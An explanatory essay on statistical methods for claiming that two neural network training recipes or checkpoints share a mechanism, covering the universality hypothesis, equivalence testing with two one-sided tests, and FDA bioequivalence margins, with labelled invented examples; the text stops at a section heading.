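# Statistically supporting claims that two models share a mechanism

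## Why finding no difference does not show sameness

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them until the network does well on its data. The researchers' choices of architecture, data, optimiser (the rule for adjusting the weights) and other settings make up a *recipe*. The recipe does not include the random seed, which determines the starting weights and usually the order of the training examples. A *run* is one model trained from one seed. A *checkpoint* is one fixed set of trained weights, such as a model that a company publishes. Two runs of the same recipe end with different weights but often score about equally well on the test inputs, or *items*.

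Mechanistic interpretability studies *mechanisms*, the internal computations by which models produce behaviours, and describes them in terms of features and circuits. A *feature* is a direction or unit in a model's activations (the intermediate numbers it computes) that represents a property of the input, such as a curve in an image. A *circuit* is a subset of the model's components and connections said to carry out a behaviour. In transformers, the architecture behind current language models, these components are often attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. To check that a circuit matters, researchers ablate it (remove its contribution) and measure how far performance falls.

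The *universality hypothesis* is the conjecture that different models trained on similar tasks learn the same features and circuits. Whether studying one network teaches us anything about another depends on it. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) offered it as one of three deliberately speculative claims. They had found curve detectors and another low-level feature in several image models, but called this evidence anecdotal. They also warned that a fur-texture detector and a dog-body detector could respond to nearly the same images, and so correlate strongly, despite being importantly different features.

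Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, distinguish two forms of the universality hypothesis. The strong form holds that the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. The weak form holds that models share common principles but each implements them in somewhat arbitrary features and circuits. Their experiments on small networks favoured the weak form and went against the strong one, and later evidence has not changed this much. A survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Understanding AI from the Inside*, defines the weak form as shared algorithms and the strong form as shared internal representations. It finds the weak form supported by attention patterns, features and circuits that recur across models. Support for the strong form comes mostly from similarity scores, and recent studies have found those results fragile.

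### An invented example

The numbers in this example are made up, and later sections use them again. Recipes A and B differ only in the optimiser. Both train small language models that learn to continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, and a researcher attributes this ability to a circuit of a few attention heads. She trains three runs of each recipe, ablates the circuit in every run, and records the share of task performance lost. A share of 0 means the model does just as well without the circuit, and a share of 1 means it loses all its performance on the task.

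| Recipe (invented data) | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.04 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.05 |

The means differ by 0.02, and a standard t-test gives a P value of about 0.62 (coincidentally also the mean of recipe A). This does not show that the two recipes learn "the same circuit", though a careless author would report that it does.

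### What the P value means

A significance test begins by assuming a *null hypothesis*, here that the true difference between the recipes' averages is zero. It then divides the observed difference by its standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary if the researcher trained fresh runs:

SE = √(0.04²/3 + 0.05²/3) ≈ 0.037, so t = 0.02 / 0.037 ≈ 0.54.

*Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) defines the P value as the probability that the test statistic would be at least as large as the one observed if every assumption behind the calculation, including the null hypothesis, were correct. So if A and B had identical averages, about 62 per cent of such experiments would show a gap at least this large relative to its standard error. By convention, researchers reject the null hypothesis only when P is 0.05 or below.

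The six shares are therefore unsurprising if the recipes do not differ, but they are just as unsurprising under many other hypotheses. The observed difference of 0.02 is as far from 0.04 as from zero, so a test of the hypothesis that the true difference is 0.04 also gives P = 0.62. A test of the hypothesis that it is 0.02 gives P = 1. If a high P value counted in favour of a hypothesis, these data would favour a true difference of 0.02 over no difference.

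The 95 per cent confidence interval contains every difference the test would not reject, and here it runs from about −0.08 to 0.12. Recipe A's circuit might account for as much as 12 percentage points more of the task than recipe B's, or as much as 8 points less. The runs vary so much that the observed gap would have to exceed roughly 0.10 to be significant, so the experiment would usually miss a true difference of a few points.

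A high P value also doesn't distinguish a precise study from an imprecise one. If the difference and both standard deviations were ten times smaller, P would still be 0.62, but the interval would run from −0.008 to 0.012, which would be good evidence that any difference is tiny. Halsey (2025) notes in *Saying 'no' with confidence* that conventional P-value analysis can only provide evidence against the null hypothesis, never for it. Support for sameness has to come from another method, such as an equivalence test, where the null hypothesis is that the difference is large enough to matter and rejecting it supports sameness.

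Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, describe a trial of two treatments for bleeding veins that enrolled 100 patients, although the reported sample-size calculation had called for 1,800. The trial had a 5 per cent chance of detecting the difference that the investigators considered worthwhile. The investigators found no significant difference and concluded that the treatments were equally effective, even though the confidence interval allowed the cure rates to differ by up to 20 percentage points. The same error can lead doctors to overlook a treatment that works. Of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after heart attacks, only five were significant on their own, but all 24 together showed a 22 per cent reduction in mortality. Altman and Bland think the non-significant trials are why doctors took so long to recognise the value of streptokinase, the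 main drug in the group.

Despite thirty years of such warnings, researchers still often treat a non-significant result as evidence of no effect. Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, read the discussion sections of 599 articles from ten journals, each of which mentioned a non-significant finding. They estimate that 76 to 85 per cent of such articles treat the finding as showing no effect, and that only 4 to 8 per cent openly consider that the study may have missed a real one. Nobody seems to have made a comparable count for machine learning, but the evidence there is, if anything, weaker. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, observe that claims of equal performance often rest on two or three runs per method.

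### Four things that could be the same

It is unclear what the phrase "the same circuit" refers to, and better statistics alone would not settle that. Two models can share behaviour, giving the same outputs for the same inputs. They can share representations or features, meaning the information their activations hold and the form it takes. They can share circuit components, so that corresponding parts carry out the computation. Or they can share an algorithm, the sequence of steps in the computation, described abstractly enough that different parts could carry it out. Models can share any of the first three without sharing the next one listed.

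Networks can behave alike without sharing features. Chughtai and colleagues trained networks to combine shuffles of five objects. Given two shuffles, a network had to name the single shuffle that has the same effect as performing one after the other. The networks learned to turn each shuffle into a matrix, multiply the two matrices and read the answer off the product. Several families of matrices multiply in the way the shuffles combine, and these families were the features. Across 50 seeds of one training recipe, the networks learned the task but used different families, and different numbers of them.

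Representations can in turn agree where components do not. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, retrained small language models from many seeds and matched each attention head to the most similar head in the same layer of the other runs. In one eight-layer model, the average similarity fell from 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth. The residual stream, the shared channel that all heads read from and write to, was comparatively stable. This result concerns representations as a whole, so individual features might still differ. *What, Where, and How* (2026) reports a related split between two models of computer code. The models had dedicated circuitry for the same concepts, but they processed those concepts at different depths and their circuits built up differently over the layers. With only two models, the study could not isolate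 the cause.

Two checkpoints from a single training run can share components without sharing an algorithm. The shuffle networks of Chughtai and colleagues first memorise the answers to their training examples and only later switch to multiplying matrices, using the same input, hidden and output layers for both methods. A circuit diagram drawn at the level of layers would look identical for the early and late checkpoints, and both answer the training examples correctly.

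Sharing an algorithm does not imply sharing the other three. Chughtai and colleagues trained two architectures on seven related tasks, including the shuffle task, with four seeds each, and found the same matrix algorithm throughout, although the features differed. Whether two algorithms count as the same also depends on how coarsely one describes them. In 2023 Zhong and colleagues reported that networks trained on identical data learned entirely separate circuits for modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) re-examined those networks and argued that, under certain conditions on how they encode the numbers, all of them build the same class of geometric shapes in their activations. Both descriptions could be accurate, so an author who claims a shared algorithm should say at what level of detail the claim holds.

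In the invented example, ablation measures what share of the task depends on particular components, the named heads. Even if the true shares for A and B were exactly equal, the heads might do different things in the two recipes.

### Two checkpoints or two recipes

A claim of sameness must also specify the population of models it covers. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) separate conclusions about an artifact, the particular trained model tested, from conclusions about the procedure that produced it. They retrained BERT, an early language model from Google, from 25 different seeds. Thousands of papers had studied BERT through a few published checkpoints. The original checkpoint scored within the range of the new runs on most tasks, but it beat all 25 at recognising duplicate questions and did worse than they did on a reading-comprehension benchmark. Slight differences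 in the training set-up may explain part of this, but a researcher with only the original checkpoint could not have known that these scores were untypical.

If the claim is that two checkpoints behave alike, both models are fixed and the test items are the sample. More items make the comparison more precise, and no further training is necessary. If the claim is about two recipes, the runs are the sample. Knopov and Shvai write the uncertainty of an estimated difference between recipes as

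Var(difference) = (σ²_A + v_A)/n_A + (σ²_B + v_B)/n_B,

where σ² is the variance between runs of a recipe, v is the noise from having a finite set of items, and n is the number of runs. A larger test set shrinks v and leaves σ² untouched. A million items scored on one run of each recipe would reveal almost nothing about the recipes. (The formula assumes fresh items for every run. When all runs share one test set, as they usually do, the conclusion holds for that test set.)

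The invented data show how badly comparing a single pair of checkpoints can mislead. A leads by 0.02 when only the first run of each recipe is compared, B leads by 0.07 with only the second runs, and A leads by 0.11 with only the third. Each result could be precise and correct for the two models compared.

Even with plenty of runs, most analyses compare averages. Sellam and colleagues, for example, estimate expected performance averaged over seeds. An average suits the question of which recipe to use, but not the claim that a recipe *produces* a certain mechanism, which most readers will take to mean that every run, or nearly every run, has it. Suppose a recipe C, also invented, has shares of 0.93, 0.91 and 0.02. Its mean is 0.62, the same as recipe A's, but two of its runs depend almost wholly on the circuit and the third hardly uses it.

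Something like this happens in real networks. Across the 50 seeds of the shuffle task, Chughtai and colleagues found two families of matrices in many runs, three others less often, and one in none. An average over those seeds does not describe any particular network. A claim about every run is a claim about a proportion, and a few successes are weak evidence for it. A training procedure that produces the circuit in only 37 per cent of runs will still produce it in three runs out of three about one time in twenty.

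## Testing for equivalence with two one-sided tests

A researcher who wants to run an equivalence test begins by fixing a *margin*, written δ, the smallest difference that would matter (the next section deals with how to choose it). If Δ is the true difference between two recipes' averages, the hypotheses are

null: |Δ| ≥ δ

alternative: |Δ| < δ.

In an ordinary significance test, a small, noisy experiment makes a finding of no difference more likely. In an equivalence test, such an experiment will usually fail to reject the null hypothesis and so fail to show equivalence, which leaves open whether the recipes differ. Rejecting the null hypothesis doesn't show that the recipes are identical either, because no statistical test can support the hypothesis that an effect is exactly zero (Lakens, 2017, *Equivalence Tests*).

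In the invented example, the researcher decided before training that a gap of 0.08 between recipes A and B in the share of performance lost would matter. She observed a gap of 0.02.

### The two tests

The null hypothesis is that Δ is either at least δ or at most −δ. In *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach*, Schuirmann (1987) tests these two possibilities separately and concludes equivalence only if he can reject both. Schuirmann, a statistician at the US Food and Drug Administration, needed a way to show that a generic drug reaches the bloodstream to the same extent as the original. The procedure, usually shortened to TOST, is now the standard equivalence test.

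With d for the observed difference and SE for its standard error, the two statistics are

t_L = (d + δ) / SE and t_U = (d − δ) / SE.

Each test is an ordinary t-test of Δ against −δ or δ instead of zero. A large positive t_L is evidence that Δ lies above −δ, and a large negative t_U is evidence that Δ lies below δ.

Schuirmann assumed that both products vary equally. Two training recipes may not, so Knopov and Shvai use Welch's version of the t-test, which allows each recipe its own standard deviation s. Its degrees of freedom, which determine how large a t value the test demands, are

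ν = (s_A²/n_A + s_B²/n_B)² / [ (s_A²/n_A)²/(n_A − 1) + (s_B²/n_B)²/(n_B − 1) ].

For three runs per recipe, SE is 0.037 and ν is about 3.8. Then t_L = 0.10/0.037 ≈ 2.7, with a one-sided P value of about 0.03, and t_U = −0.06/0.037 ≈ −1.62, with a P value of about 0.09. The claim needs both tests to succeed, so the larger P value is the overall result and usually the only one researchers report. Here it is 0.09, above the conventional threshold of 0.05. The ordinary test found no significant difference between the recipes (P = 0.62), and TOST does not show that they are equivalent, so three runs per recipe were too few to settle the question.

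Suppose she had trained eight runs of each recipe and found the same means and standard deviations. SE falls to 0.023 and ν rises to about 13.4. Now t_L is 4.42 and t_U is −2.65, the larger P value is about 0.01, and she can claim equivalence at a margin of 0.08.

Schuirmann proposed TOST to replace what he called the power approach, then a standard method in drug studies. Under that approach, analysts declared two products equivalent if the ordinary test found no significant difference and had an estimated power of at least 80 per cent to detect a difference as large as the margin. Schuirmann showed that this can favour less precise studies. With a margin of 20 units, 10 degrees of freedom and an observed difference of 10, the power approach declares equivalence if the standard error is 6 but not if it is 2, because the difference is then significant. TOST gives the opposite result in both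 cases. The power approach also has no fixed error rate. Its worst-case chance of wrongly declaring equivalence is 6 per cent with 10 degrees of freedom and nearly 10 per cent with 40, and it approaches 20 per cent in very large studies.

### Why the interval is 90 per cent and not 95

TOST is equivalent to checking whether the ordinary 90 per cent confidence interval lies entirely between −δ and δ, which is easier to read. Let t* be the value that cuts off 5 per cent in one tail of the t distribution. The upper test succeeds when t_U < −t*, which rearranges to d + t*·SE < δ. The lower test succeeds when d − t*·SE > −δ. The values d − t*·SE and d + t*·SE are the ends of the 90 per cent interval, because 5 per cent is left out at each end.

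With three runs, t* is 2.16 and the interval is −0.06 to 0.10, so its upper end lies outside the margin. With eight runs, t* is 1.77 and the interval is −0.02 to 0.06, which is inside the margin.

With a 90 per cent interval, the chance of falsely claiming equivalence is at most 5 per cent. Suppose the true difference is exactly δ. The interval misses δ 10 per cent of the time, but in half of those cases it lies wholly above δ, so nobody would claim equivalence. A false claim requires the upper end to fall below δ, which happens at most 5 per cent of the time. The same argument applies at −δ, and the two error rates do not add because the true difference cannot equal both δ and −δ. Requiring a 95 per cent interval to fit inside the margin is also valid but stricter, with an error rate of 2.5 per cent.

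A researcher who would rather report 95 per cent confidence can do so without changing the test, by extending the 90 per cent interval to zero if it does not already contain it. When the true difference is positive, the extended interval misses it only if the upper end is too low, which happens 5 per cent of the time. The same reasoning applies to the lower end when the difference is negative. The interval from −0.02 to 0.06 already contains zero, so she can report it unchanged as a 95 per cent interval of this kind.

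Knopov and Shvai recommend reporting the 90 per cent interval with the margin. A reader who thinks 0.08 is too wide can then see that the eight-run result would also support equivalence at a margin of 0.07 but not at 0.05.

These tests compare averages. Given enough runs, recipes A and C would pass TOST as equivalent if their true means were equal, even though one of C's three runs hardly used the circuit.

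### Different but equivalent

A researcher can use an ordinary test to check whether the difference could be zero, and TOST to check whether it could be as large as the margin. Running both gives one of four possible results. The table keeps the invented example's standard deviations of 0.04 and 0.05 and the margin of 0.08.

| Observed difference (invented data) | 90% interval | 95% interval | Significantly different from zero? | Equivalent at 0.08? |
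|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02, three runs per recipe | −0.06 to 0.10 | −0.08 to 0.12 | No | No |
| 0.02, eight runs per recipe | −0.02 to 0.06 | −0.03 to 0.07 | No | Yes |
| 0.02, fifty runs per recipe | 0.005 to 0.035 | 0.002 to 0.038 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.10, eight runs per recipe | 0.06 to 0.14 | 0.05 to 0.15 | Yes | No |

The two findings from the fifty runs are compatible. Recipe A's circuit accounts for slightly more of the task, but the difference is too small to matter by the standard the researcher set. Sufficiently precise measurements will often give this result, because two different recipes rarely have exactly equal averages. It will be especially common in comparisons of two fixed checkpoints, where researchers can easily run thousands of test items and tiny differences become statistically significant.

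The textbook chapter *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* has a similar example from psychology, also with made-up numbers. Carrying heavy boxes lowers people's average mood by 0.32 points, and the researchers regard anything under half a point as negligible. With 15 people per group, the P value is 0.42 for a difference and 0.33 for equivalence, so the study is inconclusive. With 200 per group and the same averages and spreads, both tests are significant, with P values of 0.003 and 0.048. The effect observed in the small study was also inside the margin, but the study had too few people to exclude a true effect outside it.

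In the last row of the table, the recipes differ, but the interval includes 0.08, so the researcher doesn't know whether they differ by enough to matter. To claim that they do, she would have to show that the whole interval lies beyond the margin. The *TST Tutorial* describes three-sided testing, which adds this check to TOST in both directions. It controls the error rate across all three tests and has the same power to show equivalence as TOST alone, so there is little reason not to use it.

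### When only one direction matters

When a difference in one direction would be harmless, researchers can use a *non-inferiority* test, which checks only whether a new treatment is worse than the old one by at least the margin. It uses just one of the two one-sided tests. Lakens gives the example of a replication of a study that had reported harsher moral judgments among people exposed to organic food. The replication, with 184 people, found averages of 5.22 for the organic-food group and 5.25 for the control group on a seven-point scale. TOST at a margin of 0.384 gave a P value of 0.004, but Lakens notes that a single test would also have been defensible because the original prediction went in one direction.

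In the running example, the researcher might only want to know whether changing the optimiser from A's to B's weakens the model's reliance on the circuit by 0.08 or more. She then needs to reject only Δ ≥ 0.08, using the upper test. With three runs she still can't, because that test gave P = 0.09. If she had asked whether the change *strengthens* the reliance by 0.08 or more, she would have used the lower test and ruled that out at P = 0.03. She must choose the direction before seeing the data, because otherwise she could pick whichever test passed.

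Most claims about shared mechanisms require testing in both directions, because a circuit that matters far more in model B than in model A is as much a difference as one that matters far less.

### Distances

Many comparisons in interpretability don't produce a difference that could be positive or negative. They produce a distance: how far apart two models' output probabilities are, say, or one minus a *similarity score* (a number for how alike two circuits, feature sets or representations are). A distance D is never below zero, so only large values count against equivalence, and one test is enough:

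null: D ≥ ε

alternative: D < ε,

where ε is the margin for the distance. The researcher claims equivalence at the 5 per cent level if a one-sided 95 per cent upper confidence limit for D lies below ε.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that she trains five runs of each recipe and pairs each run of A with a different run of B. The five distances are 0.11, 0.14, 0.09, 0.13 and 0.13, with a mean of 0.12 and a standard deviation of 0.02. For ε = 0.15, t = (0.12 − 0.15)/(0.02/√5) ≈ −3.35 with 4 degrees of freedom, which gives P ≈ 0.014. The upper limit is 0.139. If she instead measured all 25 distances between a run of A and a run of B, she could not treat them as independent observations, because each run would appear in five of them.

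Distances have a further problem, which is that noise makes them larger. Let an estimated difference be the true difference Δ plus an error e that averages zero. The error cancels out in the long run if she averages the differences themselves, but not if she squares them first:

average of (Δ + e)² = Δ² + variance of e.

Even if recipes A and B had identical true averages, the absolute gap between two three-run means would average about 0.03. This gap grows with the number of quantities measured. If she recorded an ablation effect for each of 100 heads, with the same standard error of 0.037 per head, the Euclidean distance between the measured effects of two identical recipes would be about √100 × 0.037 = 0.37.

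This bias works against a claim of equivalence, so it seldom produces a false claim, but it can easily make a true one impossible to show. Researchers can correct for it by subtracting the estimated noise variance from the squared distance. Alternatively, they can estimate each head's difference twice, from separate sets of runs, and multiply the two estimates instead of squaring one, so that the errors cancel on average. Either method can give a slightly negative squared distance when the true value is near zero, and the researcher should leave it negative, since rounding it up to zero brings some of the bias back. Bootstrapping a confidence interval, which involves recomputing the distance on random resamples of the runs, adds more noise to each recomputed distance and shifts the interval upward.

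Matching can instead bias a distance downward. A researcher who compares each head in one model with the *most similar* head in another is taking the smallest of many noisy distances, which will tend to be too small. This bias is more dangerous than an upward one because it favours equivalence. She can avoid it by choosing the matches on one set of items and measuring the distances on another.

Two runs of recipe A are some distance apart, so a run of A and a run of B would be about as far apart even if the recipes were identical. If ε is smaller than that distance, no number of runs will show equivalence.

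### Paired runs

So far the runs of A and B have been unrelated. They could instead come in pairs. Since the recipes differ only in the optimiser, the researcher could give the first run of each the same seed, and do likewise for the others. She would then take the difference within each pair and test the average of those differences, with n − 1 degrees of freedom for n pairs. The standard error becomes

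SE = √[ (s_A² + s_B² − 2·r·s_A·s_B) / n ],

where r is the correlation between the paired results. If a seed that is good for A also tends to be good for B, r is positive and pairing removes noise. If r is near zero, pairing only costs degrees of freedom, and if r is negative it makes the comparison less precise.

The invented data show how much the result depends on which runs are paired. If the runs with the same number in the original table had shared a seed, the differences would be 0.02, −0.07 and 0.11. The 90 per cent interval would widen to between −0.13 and 0.17, with a TOST P value of 0.18. Swapping the second and third runs of B would change the differences to 0.02, 0.03 and 0.01, giving an interval from 0.003 to 0.037 and a P value of 0.005 from the same six numbers. A paired analysis is legitimate only if the pairs were part of the design, because otherwise a researcher could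 rearrange the runs until the test showed equivalence.

Sharing a seed may or may not make the results of two recipes correlate. Correlation is less likely when the architectures differ, because the same seed then produces starting weights that don't correspond to one another. Pairing makes more sense when two recipes start from the same partly trained model, or when comparing one set of models before and after a change. In either case, each pair counts as one independent observation, so three pairs provide only three observations.

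### Testing several quantities

A claim that two recipes share a circuit usually rests on more than one measurement. Suppose the researcher wants to show that A and B agree in accuracy, in the share of performance lost, and in a score for the heads' attention patterns. She does not need a stricter threshold for running three tests if her claim is that A and B are equivalent on *all three* measurements.

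The claim is false if at least one quantity differs by its margin or more. To make the claim anyway, she would have to pass the test for that quantity, and her chance of doing so is at most 5 per cent. Having to pass the other tests as well cannot raise that chance. This is the *intersection-union principle*, and it holds however the three measurements are correlated. Roger Berger and Jason Hsu used it in a 1996 paper on drug equivalence to explain why TOST itself needs no correction. TOST supports equivalence only if one test shows that Δ is above −δ and the other shows that it is below δ.

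Requiring every test to succeed reduces power. If each test has an 80 per cent chance of success when the recipes are equivalent, and the tests are independent, all three succeed with probability 0.8³ ≈ 0.51. For ten tests, the probability is about 0.11. To have an 80 per cent chance of passing three independent tests, she needs about 93 per cent power for each. The loss is smaller if the measurements are positively correlated, but she still needs many more runs for a long list of requirements than for a short one.

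She is more likely to claim equivalence wrongly if she tests many quantities and reports whichever pass. Suppose she tests 20 heads separately, and every one differs between the recipes by exactly the margin. If the tests are independent and each has a 5 per cent error rate, the chance that at least one head passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. Berger and Senn (2014), in *Roger Berger on Stephen Senn’s “Blood Simple” with a response by Senn*, call this the *union-intersection* method and explain that, unlike in the intersection-union method, the individual tests need a stricter level to keep the overall error at 5 per cent. The simplest correction divides the level by the number of tests, which here gives 0.25 per cent per head, or a 99.5 per cent interval inside the margin.

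A report that "17 of the 20 heads are equivalent" also needs the correction, because the 17 were picked using their test results. She would not need it if she had named those 17 heads in advance and claimed equivalence for all of them.

### Objections to the method

One complaint about TOST is that it is too conservative when data are few. If the standard error exceeds δ/t*, the interval is too wide to fit within the margin, so even an observed difference of zero cannot support a claim of equivalence. The three-run example is just within that limit. If the two observed means had been identical, the interval would have run from −0.0799 to 0.0799 and only just passed. In even noisier experiments, the chances of falsely and correctly claiming equivalence both drop far below 5 per cent. Statisticians have constructed more powerful tests that still keep the chance of a false claim to at most 5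 per cent.

These tests gain some of their power by declaring equivalence in studies whose standard errors are too large for TOST to do so. Some of them accept larger observed differences as the data get noisier, and Schuirmann objected to a similar flaw in the power approach. I would not want a claim about two neural networks to depend on this behavior. If a researcher's interval is too wide, it is simpler to train more runs.

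TOST could be too lenient with few runs, because Welch's method is approximate. Knopov and Shvai checked this by simulation, with between 2 and 20 runs per method and true differences exactly at the margin. Across 108 such settings, the highest rate of false equivalence was 6.3 per cent, about what chance would produce if the true rate were 5 per cent. When they made the variation between runs skewed or heavy-tailed, the rate never exceeded 5.3 per cent.

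Lindley (1998), in *Decision Analysis and Bioequivalence Trials*, rejects the whole approach. He argues that declaring two drugs equivalent is a decision, so it should depend on the consequences of being wrong in each direction, and he shows that an analysis based on those consequences can give seriously different answers from significance tests. This argument is strong where a single body decides and can state the consequences, as a drug regulator might. It is weaker for a published claim about two recipes, because readers will use the claim for different purposes. An interval and a stated error rate are useful to most of them, though someone deciding whether to rely on a safety check developed on the other model should weigh the consequences of being wrong.

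The most common objection is that the result depends on the margin. With eight runs, A and B are equivalent at a margin of 0.08 but not at 0.05, and Koobs and Koning (2026), in *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins*, say that researchers can rarely justify their choice objectively. They propose reporting a margin calculated from the data that bounds the size of the true effect with a chosen probability. A simple version is the end of the 90 per cent interval farther from zero, which is the smallest margin that TOST would have supported. For the invented data, this is about 0.10 with three runs and 0.06 with eight, each with 95 per cent confidence. Koobs and Koning also give a curve of margins, one for each level of confidence. Unlike the ordinary interval, the curve stays valid even if the researcher picks a point on it after seeing the results. Their method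 uses e-values, a measure of evidence that allows the error level to depend on the data.

In a shorter article, Koobs and Koning write that the main difficulty is forcing the question into a test of a single margin, rather than choosing the right margin. That seems right for reporting, and a paper that gives the bound will be more useful than one that says only whether the models passed the test. But a bound of 0.06 supports the claim that A and B are alike only if someone judges a difference of 0.06 too small to matter, and that judgment is easily biased if it is made after seeing the number.

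## How drug regulators set the margin, and how to set one for models

Drug regulators publish their margins before anyone runs a trial. To sell a generic drug, a company must show that the drug is *bioequivalent* to the original, which means the body absorbs the active ingredient from both to about the same extent and at about the same speed. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has spent decades deciding what "about the same" should mean, and much of its reasoning also applies to models.

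### Average bioequivalence

In a typical trial, which uses a *crossover* design, healthy volunteers take a single dose of each product in random order, with enough time between doses for the drug to leave their bodies. The FDA's *Bioequivalence Studies With Pharmacokinetic Endpoints for Drugs Submitted Under an ANDA* (2026), its current guidance for makers of generics, recommends taking 12 to 18 blood samples per dose for most drugs. Researchers plot the drug's concentration over time and summarise the curve with two numbers. The area under the curve (AUC) measures total exposure, and the peak (Cmax) reflects how quickly the drug enters the blood.

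Researchers analyse the logarithms of these numbers because the factors that affect drug levels have multiplicative effects. Someone who clears a drug from the body half as fast as average has double the average AUC from either product. On the log scale, this doubling adds the same amount to both measurements, so it cancels when the researchers subtract one from the other. Averaging the log differences and converting back gives the ratio of the products' geometric means.

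The generic passes if the 90 per cent confidence interval for this ratio lies between 80.00 and 125.00 per cent, for both AUC and Cmax. The FDA rounds to two decimal places, so an upper end of 125.00 passes and 125.01 fails. The limits look lopsided, but

ln 0.80 = −0.2231 and ln 1.25 = 0.2231,

so the rule is just TOST on the log scale with δ = 0.2231. Because of this symmetry, it makes no difference which product is the numerator. If the generic delivers 80 per cent of the original's exposure, the original delivers 125 per cent of the generic's. Limits of 80 and 120 per cent would not have this property.

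The 80 per cent limit comes from clinical judgement, not from a theory. The FDA's draft *Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence* (2022) attributes the range to a judgement that products outside it should not reach the market. The agency applies the same range to a wide variety of drugs.

The whole interval has to fit within these limits, so they do not allow a typical generic to be 20 per cent weaker than the original. In an invented example, 24 volunteers complete a crossover trial, and the drug's within-subject standard deviation, the spread between repeated doses in the same person, is 0.25 on the log scale. The interval then extends about 0.124 on each side of the estimate on that scale. An observed ratio of 105 per cent gives an interval of 93 to 119 per cent, which passes, but 112 per cent gives 99 to 127 per cent, which fails.

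### Margins that scale with the reference product

The FDA calls a drug highly variable if its within-subject variability is at least 30 per cent, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.294 on the log scale. With a standard deviation of 0.40 and the same 24 volunteers, the interval would extend 0.198 to each side. The generic could pass only with an observed ratio between about 97.5 and 102.5 per cent, and the original could easily fail a comparison with itself. A much larger trial would solve this but would give the drug to many more healthy people.

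The FDA instead allows a *reference-scaled* margin, which widens with the variability of the original (the reference product):

|μ_T − μ_R| ≤ (ln 1.25 / 0.25) × σ_WR ≈ 0.893 × σ_WR.

Here μ_T and μ_R are the true log averages of the test and reference products, and σ_WR is the reference product's within-subject standard deviation. The regulator chose the constant 0.25, which is the value of σ_WR at which the scaled limits would equal 80 and 125 per cent. For σ_WR = 0.40 the margin is 0.357, which converts to limits of about 70 and 143 per cent. The usual justification is that patients taking the reference product already experience swings of this size from dose to dose, so a comparatively small shift in the average is unlikely to harm them.

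To estimate σ_WR, the company has to give at least some volunteers the reference product twice. The estimate is uncertain, so the FDA, in the August 2021 draft of its guidance for generics, does not treat it as exact. It computes a 95 per cent upper confidence bound for

(μ_T − μ_R)² − 0.797 × σ_WR²,

where 0.797 is the square of 0.893, and requires the bound to be zero or below. The observed ratio must also lie between 80 and 125 per cent. A generic with an observed ratio of 130 per cent would therefore fail however large the trial, even though 130 is well inside the scaled limits.

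Scaling begins only when the estimated spread reaches 0.294, and at that point the limits jump from 80–125 to about 77–130 per cent. Because the spread is estimated from the trial itself, a product can get the wider limits by luck. A constant of 0.294 instead of 0.25 would have removed the jump.

### Drugs for which small differences are dangerous

For a *narrow therapeutic index* drug, such as the blood thinner warfarin, a small change in dose or blood level can cause a life-threatening reaction or a serious failure of treatment. In the 2021 draft, the FDA sets three conditions for these drugs. The difference in log averages must pass a scaled test with the margin

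(ln(1/0.9) / 0.10) × σ_WR ≈ 1.054 × σ_WR.

The generic must also pass the ordinary 80–125 test, which stops the scaled limits from becoming too wide. Finally, the generic must not be much less consistent than the original. The upper end of the 90 per cent confidence interval for σ_WT/σ_WR, the ratio of the generic's within-subject standard deviation to the original's, can be at most 2.5.

With σ_WR = 0.10, the scaled limits are 90 and 111 per cent, and with σ_WR = 0.05 they are about 95 and 105 per cent. The multiplier, 1.054, is larger than the 0.893 used for highly variable drugs. The rules are still stricter because the margin shrinks when the reference product is consistent, whereas an ordinary drug keeps the full 80–125 per cent range regardless.

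### Comparing spreads as well as averages

*Population bioequivalence* combines averages and variances in one criterion. In the 2022 draft, the FDA defines it as

[(μ_T − μ_R)² + σ_T² − σ_R²] / σ_R² < 2.089,

where σ_T² and σ_R² are the total variances of the two products. If σ_R² is below 0.01, then 0.01 replaces it in the denominator, so that a very consistent reference product does not make the test impossible to pass. The idea is to compare the typical difference between a test and a reference unit with the typical difference between two reference units. The FDA uses the method mainly for laboratory tests of products such as nasal sprays.

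Recipe C from the invented example shows why variances matter. It has the same mean as recipe A, but one of its runs hardly uses the circuit. The variances are 0.270 for C and 0.0016 for A. With A as the reference, the criterion comes to about 27, far above the limit of 2.089. The FDA chose that limit for log-scale drug measurements, so this comparison is only an illustration.

With C as the reference and A as the test recipe, the criterion is about −1, so A passes easily. A would still pass if its average differed from C's by 0.9, almost the whole range from 0 to 1, because the criterion lets a reduction in variance offset a difference in averages. That may be tolerable for medicines, since patients benefit from a more consistent product, but it makes no sense for a claim that two recipes produce the same mechanism. A researcher who wants to compare spreads should set a separate margin on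 their ratio, with both an upper and a lower limit.

*Individual bioequivalence* was meant to ensure that a patient already doing well on the original could switch to the generic. It added a term for how much the difference between the products varies from person to person, since two products can match on average even when some people do better on one and some on the other. The FDA introduced it alongside population bioequivalence in 2001 but reported in the 2022 draft that regulators were not using it. Critics had objected that it required volunteers to take each product at least twice, that trials rarely found convincing evidence of this person-to-person variation, and that it allowed the same trade-off between averages and variances.

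### The rules in 2026

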